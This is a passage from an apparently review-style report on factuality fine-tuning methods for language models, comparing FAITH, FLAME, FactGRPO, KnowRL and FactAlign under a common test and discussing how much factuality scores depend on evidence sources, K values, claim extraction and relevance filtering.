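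FAITH's answers are short because its SFT examples are questions with answers of a few words. The average biography shrank from 274 words to 3 after SFT and stayed at 3 after PPO. FAITH's reward counts an answer as right if it contains the correct answer or is contained in it. That rule can give credit to incomplete answers, but the biographies were already short before the reward had any effect.

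To compare the rewards more generally, they used each one to score the answers of all the methods. FLAME's reward gave the base model's answers higher scores than those of the FLAME-trained model. FactGRPO's reward gave higher scores to its own model's answers, but only because the other models' answers did not follow the required format.

### How much the scores depend on the scorer

Amatya and colleagues kept the answers the same and changed one part of the scoring at a time. Several of these changes moved the scores more than any training method did, excluding FAITH.

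When the claims in biographies were checked against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the base model's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%, because Wikipedia supported only about two-fifths of the claims that the web supported. FLAME and FactGRPO moved from just below the base model to above it, and FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant, so a researcher who used only Wikipedia would have reported an improvement.

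On biographies, the methods ranked in the same order at every value of *K*, but their scores depended on it. The base model's F1@K was 44.2% with *K* at 5, 37.1% at 20 and 33.1% at 29. With *K* at 20, the trained models that wrote long answers ranged only from 35.0% to 39.9%. The choice of *K* therefore matters mainly for comparing scores across papers or judging whether a small gain is significant.

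When VeriScore extracted claims from the same answers twice, the two lists matched for fewer than half of the answers. Averaging over hundreds of answers reduces this noise, but a difference of a point or two on a small test could easily be due to it.

The relevance filter lowered the precision of models that wrote long answers by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on AlpacaFact.

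Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand, 50 from each of the six models. They used only the search results, without seeing the automatic labels, and agreed on 78% of the claims. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected.

This suggests that the precision figures are too low. If the same error rates applied to the base model's biographies, the evidence would support about 57% of the claims (0.351 × 0.97 + 0.649 × 0.35) instead of 35.1%. The estimate is rough because the sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims and the error rates leave out claims on which the annotators disagreed. If the error rates are the same for all the models, the errors also make differences between models look about 1.6 times as large as they are.

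The relevance filter made similar mistakes. Annotators agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one, so filler probably accounts for only a little more than half of the drop in precision.

### How far the negative result reaches

The common test could detect small effects, since a change of 1.7 points in F1@20 was significant on biographies. It therefore gives good evidence that these methods do not produce large gains on an 8B model with this much training. It gives much weaker evidence about the methods as their designers intended them, because several ran under conditions that did not suit them:

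- **FLAME** is meant to use the model's own answers as SFT examples. In the common test, the examples came from people and from Llama-2 70B, a different model.
- **KnowRL** was designed for models that mark off their reasoning with tags. The 8B model never wrote the tags, and the factuality term looked up Wikipedia pages by title, which ordinary questions do not have. On questions calling for long answers, only the score for the final answer gave the model anything to learn from.
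- **FactGRPO** had about a tenth of the original steps, and the original researchers trained the whole model instead of an adapter.
- **FAITH** was trained and tested on short answers. Amatya and colleagues count long answers as within its scope because its designers present it as a general method, but Dong and colleagues define their task as producing a short answer.

Ren and colleagues also used adapters, as did Dong and colleagues, so adapters alone are not a general objection. A more general problem is that Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, and a second run with a different random seed might change the scores by as much as the differences in the table. When Amatya and colleagues published, only one of the five original teams had replied to their questions, so some differences between the papers and the released code remain unexplained.

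FactAlign suggests that the training run can matter a great deal. The released model, which its designers trained in full, improved by a clear margin. On the common test, Amatya and colleagues' own version matched the base model on biographies and did slightly worse than it on AlpacaFact. The base models and questions also differed, which could also explain the gap.

### No common test of SFT, DPO and debate

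No published study appears to have tested SFT, DPO and a debate-and-verification pipeline on the same long questions. The closest comparison is the table of SimpleQA results above, which includes SFT, DPO and Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answer. Self-Refine barely changed the results (6 right answers instead of 5). But it involves no debate or search for evidence, and SimpleQA's short answers leave very little to correct.

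Separate studies cannot fill this gap because their scores are not on a common scale. In Fu and colleagues' pipeline, checking and revision raised precision by 14 points, from 58% to 72%. In Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' experiment, SFT followed by DPO raised it by 23 points, from 45% to 68%. The larger gain does not show that training works better, because Fu and colleagues revised science articles written by a very small model and scored them with SAFE, while Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained an 8B model on general factual questions and scored it with VeriScore. Amatya and colleagues found that changing only the evidence source can move precision by about 21 points on the same answers, more than twice the 9-point difference between these two gains.

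The pipeline can also search the web while it revises, whereas a model trained with SFT or DPO usually answers from memory. The scorer then searches the web to check the result. If the pipeline scored higher, the cause could be the debate, the search or the stronger model doing the checking. Separating these causes would require giving the trained model the same search tool and a similar amount of computing per answer.

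Separate studies also can't show whether combining DPO with a checking pipeline would add to the gains from either alone. If DPO removes the false claims that a checker would have caught, the pipeline will have little left to correct. But if DPO mainly removes low-confidence claims, the remaining mistakes may be high-confidence ones that a checker with outside evidence could still find.

Neither common test measured organisation. Janiak and colleagues scored conciseness and grammatical correctness, but none of their criteria required the grader to notice paragraphs in the wrong order. Amatya and colleagues scored only claims and short answers, so a method that put every paragraph in the wrong order would have lost no points.
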